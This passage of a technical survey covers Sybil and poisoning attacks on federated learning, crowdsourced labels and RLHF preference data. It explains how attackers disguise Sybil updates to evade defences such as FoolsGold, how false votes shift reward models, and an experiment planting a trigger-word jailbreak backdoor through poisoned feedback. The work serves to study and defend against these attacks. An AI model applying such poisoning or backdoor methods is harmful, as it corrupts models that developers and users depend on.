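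Credentials can also end up on the wrong device. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (2026) describes a test with five small computers as clients and two authentication mechanisms switched on. A sixth computer joined with credentials taken from one of the five.

None of these papers documents a Sybil attack on a deployed federated learning system. In 2026, *XFED* described a hypothetical poisoning attack on Gboard, in which malware silently infects Android phones and alters their updates. It chose malware over fake clients because client verification might detect fake clients. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred. As Shejwalkar and colleagues pointed out, an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%.

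## Disguised Sybils and identity checks, 2020 to 2026

FoolsGold ignores clients whose updates are too similar, so an attacker who knows about it will try to make the Sybils' updates differ. Fung and colleagues pointed out that less similar updates make the Sybils harder to detect but push the model less directly towards the attacker's goal.

A simplified calculation shows how much disguise can weaken an attack. Suppose the server limits every update to a length of 1, and each Sybil's update combines a part of length p towards the attacker's goal with a part of length q in its own random direction. In a model with many parameters, random directions are almost at right angles to one another and to the goal, so p² + q² = 1 and the cosine similarity of two Sybils' updates is about p². Lowering the similarity to 0.25 means reducing p from 1 to 0.5, so the attacker needs twice as many Sybils for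 the same effect. At a similarity of zero, p is also zero and the updates no longer move the model towards the goal.

### Two attacks on FoolsGold

Sybils that coordinate can get better terms by using differences that cancel out. One Sybil adds a random vector ζ to its poisoned update a₁, and another subtracts the same vector from its update a₂. The two updates now look different, but their sum has not changed:

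(a₁ + ζ) + (a₂ − ζ) = a₁ + a₂

In the example above, the similarity of such a pair is p² − q², which reaches zero when p is about 0.71. The two Sybils can therefore look unrelated and still keep about 71% of their push. Larger groups can use several cancelling pairs at right angles to one another.

Fung and colleagues tested an attack on MNIST in which five Sybils added perturbations to disguise the poison they shared. The attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all the parameters, but failed when it compared only the most important 10%, because that comparison left out the perturbations and kept the shared poison. When FoolsGold compared only 1%, honest clients began to look like Sybils too, and the model lost accuracy. Weighting every parameter by its importance worked about as well as the best cut-off.

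The other attack exploits FoolsGold's memory of past updates. The Sybils calculate how similar their own histories are and send poisoned updates only when the similarity is below a chosen threshold. A lower threshold makes detection less likely, but the Sybils then poison less often. If they poison only a quarter of the time, the attacker needs four Sybils to match the influence of each opposing honest client.

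In a test with two Sybils on MNIST, FoolsGold detected the attack whenever the threshold was above 0.27. Below that, the attack escaped detection, and its success depended on the number of Sybils. Fung and colleagues concluded that enough Sybils with a low enough threshold can defeat FoolsGold on the datasets they used. They thought the right combination would be hard to find because it depends on the number of honest clients and their data, which the attacker does not know. That uncertainty matters less to an attacker who can register many more clients than the attack needs.

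### Later uses of Sybils

*SCA* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2022) used Sybils to get poisoned updates into more training rounds. The experiments trained image classifiers with 50 clients, and the server picked five participants per round. Two malicious clients that flipped labels filled 3% of these places. When each added five Sybils, the attacker filled 22%, close to the 20% expected from controlling 12 of the 60 participants. On CIFAR-10, five malicious clients with seven Sybils each lowered overall accuracy about as much as 20 malicious clients without Sybils.

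Before each submission, the attacker averaged all the poisoned models and sent the result from every client it controlled. This made the updates less unusual, so a check for abnormal gradients flagged fewer of them. But it also made them identical, which FoolsGold is designed to detect. Xiao and colleagues' server used plain averaging, which does not check for identical updates.

*Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave the Sybils generated training data, so that malicious clients did not have to share their own. To make a model classify 1s as 7s, the attacker starts with correctly labelled 7s and alters the pictures until training on them moves the model towards that error. With very uneven data, the attack succeeded on 92% of the targeted pictures in MNIST, 80% in Fashion-MNIST and 64% in CIFAR-10. The attacker controlled 20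 of the 50 original clients and added 100 Sybils, giving it 80% of all participants. With such a majority and plain averaging, much simpler attacks would probably work too. Zhuotao Lian and colleagues had already used Sybils for untargeted data poisoning in *SPoiL* (2023).

Some newer defences treat both outliers and suspicious uniformity as warning signs. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) gives each update two scores and multiplies them. The first is high if the update is close to many others, not counting its nearest neighbours. The second is high if those neighbours differ from one another, and falls to zero if they are exact copies.

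In tests on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them malicious, and very uneven data, PRODIGY reached 66% accuracy when all three attackers sent the same update, slightly displaced from the honest average. The best of five other robust rules reached only 24%. When each attacker reversed its own honest update, PRODIGY reached 61%, less than any of the other five. PRODIGY also assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that the server knows how many there are, so it cannot replace a limit on the number of Sybils.

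### Two conflicts with privacy

All these defences compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Deshmukh (2024) describes a common version of the protocol in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have the updates 2, 3 and 4. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 5, clients 1 and 3 on −7, and clients 2 and 3 on 10.

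| Client | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +5 − 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −5 + 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | +7 − 10 | 1 |
| Sum | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The server gets the correct sum and, if the clients draw their numbers from a large enough range, learns nothing else about the updates. The masks cancel out like the perturbations in the attack on FoolsGold, but the protocol applies them to every client's update.

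A server can still enforce some rules on hidden updates. To stop attackers from sending very large updates, RoFL, a protocol by Burkhalter and colleagues, requires each client to prove cryptographically that the norm of its update is within a fixed limit, without revealing the update. Deshmukh notes that such limits help less when the attacker controls many clients or targets inputs that are rare in the training data, and Sybils that flip the labels of a rare class do both.

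Under differential privacy, each client adds random noise to its update so that nobody can infer much about its data. A setting called the privacy budget, ε, controls the amount of noise, and halving ε doubles the noise. A server that expects noisy updates cannot easily tell a distorted update from one with a lot of noise added for privacy.

*Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an untargeted attack hidden in the noise added for differential privacy. The attacker controlled 20 of 100 clients and set ε = 0.3 for them, while honest clients used ε = 8. The lower value gives about 27 times as much noise for the same data. The attacker also adapted the noise to the server's aggregation rule. Against Krum, for example, all its clients sent the same noisy update. Against the trimmed mean, they pushed each parameter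 in the opposite direction from training. The table gives the resulting error rates on MNIST.

| Rule | No attack | Ordinary random noise | Adapted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 3% | 24% | 90% |
| Krum | 3% | 3% | 14% |
| Trimmed mean | 3% | 5% | 85% |

Jiang and colleagues call these clients Sybils, but they were existing participants that the attacker had compromised. An attacker who can also add clients would control a larger share of all clients. Differential privacy does not constrain the attacker either, since Sybils can add more noise to their updates than the rules require, or none, as Fung and colleagues had assumed.

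Jiang and colleagues brought the error rate back to 3% by having clients evaluate models. When training slows down, the server divides the updates into two groups, averages each group into a model, and asks randomly chosen clients how well each model fits their data. It repeats this within the group that produced the worse model and finally discards the updates that remain. This works only if most of the reports are honest, and Sybils can falsify reports as easily as updates.

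### A reference update from the server

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, argued that a server cannot tell which updates are suspicious if it has no reason to trust any of its clients. In each round, the server's own training on its small, clean "root dataset" gives it a reference update g₀. Client i, which sends the update gᵢ, then receives the trust score

TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

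The server scales all updates to the length of g₀, so enlarging an update has no effect. It then averages them, using the trust scores as weights. An update that points away from the reference gets no weight.

With fewer than 100 clean examples, FLTrust produced models as accurate as plain averaging does without an attack, even when 40% to 60% of the clients were malicious and used an attack designed to defeat FLTrust. On one version of MNIST, the error rate was 4% when 60% of the clients were malicious.

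The number of clients still matters. If ten honest clients have trust scores of 0.5, 100 Sybils with scores of 0.05 have the same total weight. Xie, Fang and Gong also defeated FLTrust with fake clients.

The main drawback is that somebody must collect and label the root dataset, and 100 examples may include few or none from a rare class, where a small number of Sybils can do the most damage. In medicine, the server would need representative patient records. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, object that hospitals set up federated learning to avoid giving a server such records. They propose checking participants' identities instead.

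### A comparison on hospital records

Tertulino and colleagues compared their identity check with several other defences on MIMIC-IV, a research database of patient records from one hospital system. The task was to predict whether a patient would die in hospital from seven facts, including age, insurance and the number of diagnoses. They divided 546,028 admissions among ten simulated hospitals. In one division, the hospitals had between 8,653 and 105,576 admissions each, and their death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%.

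Training lasted 50 rounds. Two, five, ten or 15 Sybils took part from round 10 onward, making up 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of all participants. Each Sybil claimed to have as much data as the average honest hospital.

Only 2.16% of admissions ended in death, so a model that always predicted survival would be right almost 98% of the time. The researchers therefore measured the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the model tends to give survivors the higher risk. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 0.874.

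In the label-flipping attack, each Sybil trained on 5,000 real records with the outcomes reversed. This assumes the attacker has access to realistic patient data.

| Defence | AUC with 5 Sybils (33%) | AUC with 10 Sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Norm bounding | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
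| Identity gate | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all kept the model accurate against five Sybils but did worse than plain averaging against ten. Krum's value of 0.113 means that the model gave the survivor the higher risk in about 89% of pairs, as it had been trained to do by the false labels. The Sybils formed a more coherent group than the ten honest hospitals because they all pushed the model towards the same reversed outcomes, while the hospitals had different data. Norm bounding failed because the Sybils' updates were of ordinary length. FoolsGold identified the Sybils by their similarity and gave them less than 4% of the total weight in every round.

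### Why noise defeated FoolsGold

FoolsGold did much worse against Sybils that sent random vectors. Each Sybil sent v + σεᵢ, where v was common to all of them, εᵢ was its own noise, and σ set the strength of that noise. The entries of v and εᵢ were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

The expected similarity of two such Sybils follows from the definition of cosine similarity. For a model with d parameters, v·v is about d, while products of independent vectors, such as v·εᵢ and εᵢ·εⱼ, are close to zero by comparison. So

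(v + σεᵢ)·(v + σεⱼ) ≈ d

‖v + σεᵢ‖² ≈ d(1 + σ²)

and dividing the first by the second gives a similarity of about

1/(1 + σ²)

The approximation is good here because the model had 4,225 parameters. Without noise the similarity is 1, and with σ = 1 it is 0.5. FoolsGold's history does not help if each Sybil repeats its own noise in every round, because the common part and the individual part then grow at the same rate.

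The honest hospitals' updates were more similar to one another than this, because they were all learning how the same facts relate to death. If their similarity was 0.9, for example, FoolsGold's rescaling would raise the Sybils' values from 0.5 to 1 but the hospitals' only from 0.1 to 0.2, which is too low to receive any weight. In this example, any hospital with a similarity above about 0.81 to another loses all its influence. Pardoning does not help them, because it only benefits clients that are less similar than the others.

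With five Sybils and σ = 1, the Sybils' share of the total weight rose from about a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26, and the AUC fell to 0.464. The gradual rise probably comes from the update history, in which the honest hospitals' common direction becomes clearer over time.

The trade-off that Fung and colleagues described gives no protection here, because it applies to attackers who want a particular error. These Sybils only had to ruin the model, so random differences hardly hindered them. Fung and colleagues had limited their claim for FoolsGold to targeted attacks.

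No single noise level defeated every rule. With ten Sybils, the results were as follows.

| σ | Expected similarity | Median | Krum | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | Failed | 0.888 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.500 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.792 | 0.897 | Failed |

Krum failed only when the Sybils sent identical updates. Their random vectors were much longer than honest updates, so even a little noise moved them far apart. An attacker who knows which rule the server uses can choose σ accordingly.

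### The identity gate

The gate that Tertulino and colleagues propose ignores the content of updates when it decides who may take part. It works in four steps:

1. An issuer, such as a licensing board or health ministry, checks a hospital's licence and accreditation. It then signs a credential that links the hospital's cryptographic key to an expiry date.
2. A registry, which is a program running on a blockchain, checks the signature and records the key as authorised. The issuer can revoke the authorisation later.
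3. In each round, the hospital trains the model and sends the registry a digital fingerprint of its update. The registry accepts fingerprints only from authorised keys.
4. The hospital sends the update itself to the server, which uses it only if it matches an accepted fingerprint.

The training experiments used a simpler version, in which the issuer enters each key in the registry directly. Sybils submitted 15,785 fingerprints in these experiments, and the registry rejected them all. The AUC stayed at the level measured without an attack, whether the Sybils were identical, noisy or trained on false labels, and even when they made up 60% of those trying to take part.

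These results follow from the design, since updates that the server never uses cannot affect the model. The guarantee holds only if the issuer is honest and keeps its signing key safe, the cryptography is secure, the blockchain records transactions reliably, and the server combines exactly the updates that the registry admitted. The issuer serves as the central authority that Douceur considered necessary. To create a Sybil, an attacker must deceive or corrupt the issuer, which is much harder than generating another key. But if the issuer certifies invented hospitals, the Sybil problem returns. Members must also agree on what counts as one participant, because a company that owns 12 licensed hospitals might otherwise obtain 12 credentials.

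Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that the same issuer could exclude Sybils just as well without a blockchain, at negligible cost, by signing ordinary digital certificates for the server to check. The blockchain registry lets the hospitals verify who took part without trusting the server's operator. In local tests, it added about 1% to training time. They estimated the fees for a round with ten hospitals at $28 on the main Ethereum network, or $0.14 on Arbitrum, a cheaper network built on top of it.

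### Certified hospitals that send false updates

An identity check does not stop a certified participant from cheating. To measure the effect of such cheating, Tertulino and colleagues had the one or two largest of the ten hospitals reverse their own labels, with no Sybils present. They repeated each test three times, with different divisions of the data.

| Defence | One dishonest hospital | Two dishonest hospitals |
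|---|---|---|
| Gate with plain averaging | 0.746 | 0.411 |
| Gate with median | 0.894 | 0.893 |

The averages in the first row combine runs with very different results. With two dishonest hospitals, the AUC was 0.810 in one run and about 0.2 in the other two. Plain averaging gives large hospitals more weight, and in one division the largest hospital had 19% of all admissions.

The median withstood the attack because only two of the ten hospitals were malicious, and the gate prevents them from adding Sybils to form a majority. The median with the gate also reached 0.893 against five, ten and 15 Sybils, whereas the median alone had collapsed at ten. Tertulino and colleagues therefore recommend a robust rule behind the gate unless every certified hospital is trustworthy.

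This recommendation is based on a test that was fairly easy for the median. All ten hospitals had examples of both outcomes, and the dishonest ones reversed every label. If only one hospital treated a rare disease, the median could discard its honest updates as outliers, and one or two insiders who mislabelled that disease might succeed. Tertulino and colleagues did not test this kind of targeted attack. They also created the ten hospitals by statistically dividing one hospital system's records, so real institutions might differ from one another in other ways.

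Adding the median also brings back the conflict with privacy. An identity check does not in principle require the server to read updates, so a federation could combine it with secure aggregation. The median and the fingerprint check in this design both rule this out.

### Hospitals and phones

Hospitals are well suited to identity checks because they are few and public authorities already license them. Federated learning is meant to protect their patients' privacy, which does not require the hospitals to be anonymous. If a hospital's credential is used in an attack, the issuer can hold the hospital to account.

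Phone users have no comparable licence, and device attestation does not stop one person from enrolling many phones. A similar check for phone users would require an authority to certify that each participant is a different person, for example by checking identity documents. Checking millions of users would be expensive and would deter some of them. It would also attach a name to information derived from private messages, unless the system separated the credential from the update. An attacker could still pay people to enrol and hand over their credentials.

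## From clients to human raters: what carries over to preference data

### Duplicate workers in crowd labelling

Sybils can also corrupt data that people label. On crowdsourcing platforms like Amazon Mechanical Turk, workers sign up online and earn small sums for answering questions, such as which breed of dog a photograph shows. Workers make mistakes, so the buyer of the labels usually asks several workers each question and accepts the majority's answer. This method assumes that different accounts belong to different people.

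Suppose a platform gives each question to five accounts picked at random from a large pool, and one person owns a fraction p of the pool. That person controls at least three of the five with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five workers answer each question, a person who owns 20% of the accounts has a majority on about 6% of the questions. With 40% of the accounts, that rises to about 32%, and with 60%, to about 68%. Mistakes by honest workers increase the error rate further. If honest workers get 15% of yes-or-no questions wrong, a majority of five is wrong 2.7% of the time without an attacker, and 19% of the time if someone who always answers wrongly owns 20% of the accounts.

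*Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2017) simulated 100 workers, 60 of them Sybils that usually all gave the same answer. Each question had four options, and honest workers were right 85% of the time. Majority voting found the correct answer about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing.

Sybils also distort a platform's records of which workers are reliable, because many platforms judge workers by how often they agree with the majority. In a small example with two honest workers and three Sybils, one honest worker gave six correct answers but got credit for only two. One of the Sybils got credit for six answers, most of them wrong.

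To find Sybils, Yuan and colleagues compared every pair of workers on the questions both had answered. Each matching answer counts as +1 and each differing answer as −1. The average is then multiplied by a reliability factor, which for n shared questions is

2/(1 + 1.3⁻ⁿ) − 1

This value is 0.13 for one shared question, 0.37 for three and 0.86 for ten, so two workers who happen to agree once do not look like a pair of Sybils. The method groups similar workers and checks each group against a few "golden questions", whose answers the platform already knows. The method treats a group as Sybils if it gets too many wrong.

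The researchers also found a real case on the platform ChinaCrowds, where one person ran seven of the 12 accounts working on a task. After 300 answers, the method flagged seven of the ten accounts that had taken part by then. Six were Sybils that shared a bank account, and the seventh was honest. The task paid only cents at a time, so the attacker may have wanted to collect several workers' pay and not cared about the labels. Duplicate accounts can therefore damage a dataset even if nobody is trying to poison it.

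### When the platform trusts some workers more than others

Some systems give more weight to workers with a good record. In one common method, the system estimates each answer as a weighted average, and then gives worker u the weight

wᵤ = ln(D/dᵤ)

where dᵤ is the sum of the squared differences between that worker's answers and the estimates, and D is the total of these sums over all workers. It repeats both steps until the results settle. If nine honest workers each have a sum of 100 and a malicious one has 25, the honest workers get a weight of 2.2 and the malicious one gets 3.6.

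*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that exploits this. The malicious workers agree with the majority on questions where they have little chance of changing the result, which raises their weight on the others. The test data came from 38 people who had rated the emotion in 700 short texts on a scale from −100 to 100. With 10% malicious workers (four added accounts), the targeted ratings typically changed by about ten points (the average squared change was 93.69). When 20% of workers were malicious, they had higher weights than the honest workers, even though honest workers were in the majority on every targeted text.

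The strongest form of the attack requires the attacker to know all the honest ratings and how they are combined. The attack became weaker when the attacker saw fewer of the ratings. Fang and colleagues also proposed two defences that substantially reduced the errors. One divides the ratings of a text into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. The other removes the workers whose absence would change the results most, but like Krum it requires the number of attackers to be known.

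### Paid reviewers on Dianping

On review sites, Sybil attacks have become an organised business. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2017), in *Smoke Screener or Straight Shooter*, studied Dianping, a Chinese site where people review restaurants, cinemas and other local businesses. They collected 10.5 million reviews that 3.6 million users posted between January 2014 and June 2015. They also posed as willing reviewers for a month to learn how the trade worked, but did not post any fake reviews.

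A business that wants better ratings pays an agent, who passes the job to a leader. The leader recruits people with Dianping accounts, writes the reviews or approves the reviewers' drafts, and tells them when to post. Reviewers are paid once a review has stayed online for three to seven days. Accounts with zero or one star earned $0.30 per review, while those with five or six stars earned $5.98, because readers trust them more and the site is less likely to delete their reviews. One business bought 500 positive reviews for about $3,000.

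Zheng and colleagues called the more valuable accounts "elite" Sybils. These accounts belong either to people who post harmless reviews as camouflage or to ordinary users who usually review honestly but occasionally take a paid job. They counted both as Sybils because a single leader decides what all of them post in a campaign. The ordinary users resemble compromised clients in federated learning, so an identity check would not keep them out.

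Comparing users' reviews does not expose elite Sybils, because most of what they post has nothing to do with the campaigns. The researchers therefore began with regular Sybils, who are easier to catch. They looked for groups of users who gave the same businesses one star or five stars at about the same time, and used these groups to work out when each campaign took place. They then looked for other users who repeatedly reviewed the targeted businesses during campaigns, which is less likely to be a coincidence than a single review.

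They identified 21,871 regular and 12,292 elite Sybils in 566 groups, which had run 2,164 campaigns. Dianping's own filter had removed less than 33.7% of the fake reviews. These numbers depend on the detection method, though manual checks confirmed 90.7% of a random sample of suspected elite Sybils. The data were also not a random sample of the site, because collection started from four businesses known to have bought reviews.

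The Sybils wrote at least 108,100 fake reviews, about 1% of the total. That share would hardly change an average over the whole site, but 500 fake reviews can determine the rating of one restaurant. Label flipping in federated learning is similarly more effective when it targets a class that few honest clients have in their data.

### How votes train a language model

Developers use similar judgements to improve language models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and votes for the better one. Developers then use the votes to train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y).

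Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the usual way of turning votes into scores. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of zero means that each answer wins half the votes, a gap of 1 means that A wins 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. The loss is a sum over all votes,

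L = −Σ ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

and every vote in the sum counts the same, whoever cast it.

If 70 raters vote for A and 30 for B, each vote for A pushes the gap up by an amount proportional to 1 − σ, and each vote for B pushes it down by an amount proportional to σ. The two sides balance when σ = 0.7, because 70 × 0.3 = 30 × 0.7. In general, a reward model that can fit the votes exactly will settle at a gap of

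r_A − r_B = ln(n_A/n_B)

for n_A votes for A and n_B votes for B. This is the same balance between true and false labels that decided the 2018 experiment with duplicate clients.

In the next step, the developer trains the language model to give answers with high rewards. Without a brake, the model might drift into odd text that happens to score well, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A setting called β controls the size of the penalty. As Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, explain, the best possible model under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

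π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀(y|x) is the probability of the answer under the starting model. The smaller β is, the more a given reward gap changes the model. Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of this quantity, so a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.

Two newer methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable relative to the starting model. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers that users have marked thumbs up or thumbs down, and makes the approved answers more probable and the disapproved ones less probable.

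### An example with 50 false votes

Suppose 100 honest raters compare answers A and B, and 70 prefer A. The reward gap is ln(70/30), or 0.85 in favour of A. One person then casts 50 votes for B from 50 accounts. B now has 80 votes, and the gap becomes ln(70/80), or −0.13. Forty false votes would produce a tie, and any more would put B ahead.

To see what this does to the language model, combine the formulas for the gap and for the tuned model. If the starting model gives both answers with equal probability, the tuned model's odds of A against B are

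(n_A/n_B)^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, this is the tenth power of the ratio of votes. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar use the same β in a small test of DPO.

| False votes for B | Total votes, A to B | Reward gap | Odds in the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 to 30 | 0.85 | About 4,800 to 1 for A |
| 20 | 70 to 50 | 0.34 | 29 to 1 for A |
| 40 | 70 to 70 | 0 | Even |
| 50 | 70 to 80 | −0.13 | 3.8 to 1 for B |
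| 100 | 70 to 130 | −0.62 | About 490 to 1 for B |

Training turns a modest majority among the raters into near certainty in the model, so a modest number of false votes can have a large effect, even well short of a majority. Twenty false votes leave A far ahead, but they raise the probability of B from 0.02% to 3.3%. This would do no visible harm in a digit classifier, which always gives its most probable answer. But a language model usually picks its answers at random according to their probabilities, so a model with many users would give answer B regularly.

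A stronger penalty can also reduce the effect of the false votes. With β = 1, the odds would be 2.3 to 1 for A without the false votes and 1.1 to 1 for B with 50 of them. The attack also depends on the starting model, and is most effective where that model is undecided. If the starting model had preferred A by 1,000 to 1, the 50 false votes would leave A ahead by about 260 to 1 at β = 0.1.

Some developers leave the language model unchanged and use best-of-N, which generates N answers to a prompt and returns the one the reward model scores highest. The size of the gap in reward doesn't affect the choice. If A and B are equally likely and N is 10, both appear among the ten answers in all but two of 1,024 cases. The system would therefore return A almost every time with 39 false votes and B almost every time with 41.

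The example assumes that many raters judge the same two answers, but often they do not. In a widely used public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, a single annotator wrote each prompt and ranked the two answers to it, according to *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). With only one rater per prompt, there is no majority of five to overrule a false vote. The reward model instead averages across similar prompts, so the 150 votes in the example could concern 150 different questions about, say, one medicine. How much a false vote about one prompt affects the answers to another depends on the model, and the formulas above do not cover it.

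Shapira and colleagues studied a bias of this kind that arises without an attacker. Some raters prefer answers that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong, and the reward model learns this preference. The researchers prove that training then makes such agreement more frequent whenever the agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than the others. Their proof does not depend on where the rewards come from, so it should also apply to a preference that one person creates with many accounts.

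### How the parts correspond

The table sets out the parallel with federated learning and shows where each part of it comes from.

| Federated learning | Preference data | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Rater's account | Fang and colleagues, for crowd workers |
| Update | Vote | Inference from the loss |
| Declared amount of data | Number of votes | Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, for votes that stay with clients |
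| Label flipping | Reversed preference | *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), in its title |
| Duplicate clients | Duplicate accounts | Hoang and colleagues, for comparisons of videos |

Fang and colleagues mention federated learning as another system where an attacker can introduce malicious workers, but they do not discuss language models. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022), in *Solidago*, come closest to addressing the problem of duplicate raters. They describe the software behind Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare pairs of YouTube videos. A generalised Bradley-Terry model turns these comparisons into scores. They write that the site is exposed to fake accounts, "also known as Sybil attacks", because anyone can join.

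Jiang, Liu and Sarkar make the most direct connection between federated learning and preference data. They propose training language models on preferences that stay in the hospitals, law firms or communities they come from. Each client would run DPO on its own votes, and a server would combine the updates by FedAvg, with votes in place of training examples. Raters' votes are clients' data in that system, so everything about duplicate clients applies unchanged.

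They argue that such a system would also be more robust, because a malicious client could influence only its own contribution, whereas poisoning a central dataset affects everyone who uses the model. But this holds only if an attacker is limited to one contribution. An attacker with 50 client accounts makes 50 contributions, and the server no longer receives the votes behind them.

Reversed preferences are the most familiar parallel to client attacks in federated learning. *RLHFPoison* (2023) warns that annotators could deliberately give misleading rankings, and the simplest attack in its experiments flips preference labels at random.

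The step from duplicate clients to duplicate raters of a central reward model is an inference from the formulas. FedAvg averages over clients and the reward model's loss sums over votes, and neither calculation depends on who controls a client or casts a vote. Casting 50 votes from one account therefore has the same effect on the loss as casting one vote from each of 50 accounts, just as one client with copied data has the same weight as several clones. A limit on votes per account stops one account from casting 50 votes, but it doesn't stop someone from using 50 accounts.

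An attacker can do less with one vote than with one model update. A malicious client can multiply its update by a thousand, but a rater can only choose one of two answers, and the loss function limits how much that choice can change the model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that preference labels shape the model only indirectly, which makes the effect of a single false label harder to predict. An attacker who wants more influence must cast more votes, so the number of accounts may matter even more here than in federated learning.

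### Where the comparison fails

Developers who collect preferences centrally can see far more than a federated server. They have the prompts, answers and votes, and usually the time of each vote and the account behind it. They can ask trusted staff to judge suspicious pairs again, or delete an account's votes and retrain. The evidence was a shared bank account in the ChinaCrowds case and the timing of reviews on Dianping, and a server that receives only model updates has no access to either kind.

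If 50 of a million votes are false, a random check of 1,000 votes has only about a 5% chance of including any of them. The check works better if the developer sorts votes by topic and examines the topics where the result is surprising or a few accounts supplied most of the votes.

Similarity is weaker evidence of Sybils among raters than among clients. FoolsGold treats near-identical updates as a sign of Sybils, but honest raters are supposed to agree. In the example above, 70 honest people cast the same vote, and a rule that ignored accounts with identical votes would exclude them along with the Sybils.

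Agreement between accounts becomes more informative over many questions. If 70% of honest raters prefer the more popular answer each time and decide independently, two of them agree on a given question 58% of the time. The chance that they agree on 20 questions in a row is about one in 54,000, so a group of accounts that always agree would stand out. But this comparison requires raters to judge the same pairs, and in a dataset with one vote per pair they never do. Sybils are also harder to detect when questions have only two options. In the simulations by Yuan and colleagues with 60% Sybils, their method did worst on two-option questions. It found 83% of the Sybils on those questions, and 16% of the accounts it flagged were honest.

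Sybils can also vote normally most of the time. An account that votes sensibly on cooking and programming but occasionally votes falsely on a particular medicine looks like an honest rater with one odd opinion. Elite Sybils on Dianping hide in much the same way, and the malicious workers in Fang and colleagues' attack gained influence by agreeing with the majority on questions whose outcome they could not change.

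Many preference questions have no correct answer. Raters should agree that a picture shows a 1, but they can reasonably disagree about which of two poems is better or how blunt advice should be. Golden questions require a single correct answer, and Yuan and colleagues limited their method to questions that have one. A developer can include some clear cases, such as a choice between correct and incorrect arithmetic, but Sybils can answer those honestly and vote falsely only on matters of taste.

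In the example, 80 accounts chose B, and 30 of them belong to honest people who liked it better. Nothing in a single vote distinguishes these people from the Sybils. Deleting all 80 votes would remove the attack, but it would also remove the votes of a genuine minority.

Jiang, Liu and Sarkar regard telling attackers from honest groups with different preferences as an unsolved problem for preference training across clients. They point out that Krum and the median are unreliable when honest groups want different things. In their example, a community that distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation could send the same update. They suggest comparing clients with a few trusted ones, or testing whether an update changes the model's preferences on prompts with known safe answers, but say that neither method would distinguish the community from the attacker.

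Clients and raters also differ in how easily their identities can be checked, and the difference depends on who the raters are. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Hypnosis* that companies often train on feedback from both paid annotators and ordinary users. An annotation firm has contracts with its annotators and pays them, so it can check their identities and look for shared bank accounts. In this respect, paid annotators resemble hospitals in a federation. The ChinaCrowds case shows that payment alone doesn't prevent duplicates, since someone has to compare the payment details.

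Ordinary users are more like the owners of phones. A chatbot company may know little more about them than an email address, and one person can have several. Users also write their own prompts, so an attacker can direct every vote at the same topic without waiting for the platform to assign a suitable question. But users cannot normally write the answers. In the attack that Hillel and colleagues study, the user has to get the model to produce a false statement before approving it. A malicious client in federated learning does not need this step because it supplies both the data and the labels.

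## Experiments with manipulated preference votes, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, several research groups have trained language models on deliberately false preference data. In the early experiments, the attacker could write or relabel part of the training set. Hillel and colleagues later limited the attacker to the text box and the approval and disapproval buttons that any chatbot user has.

### Attackers who can edit the data

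In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator who writes prompts that ask for something harmful, adds a secret trigger word, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the data (212 of about 42,500 pairs) lowered the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 75% to 44%, so it preferred the harmful answer more often than not. To change the language model as well, the annotator had to mislabel about 5% of the pairs. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes the answers and the reward model scores them, so the annotator no longer controls the answers or the scores.

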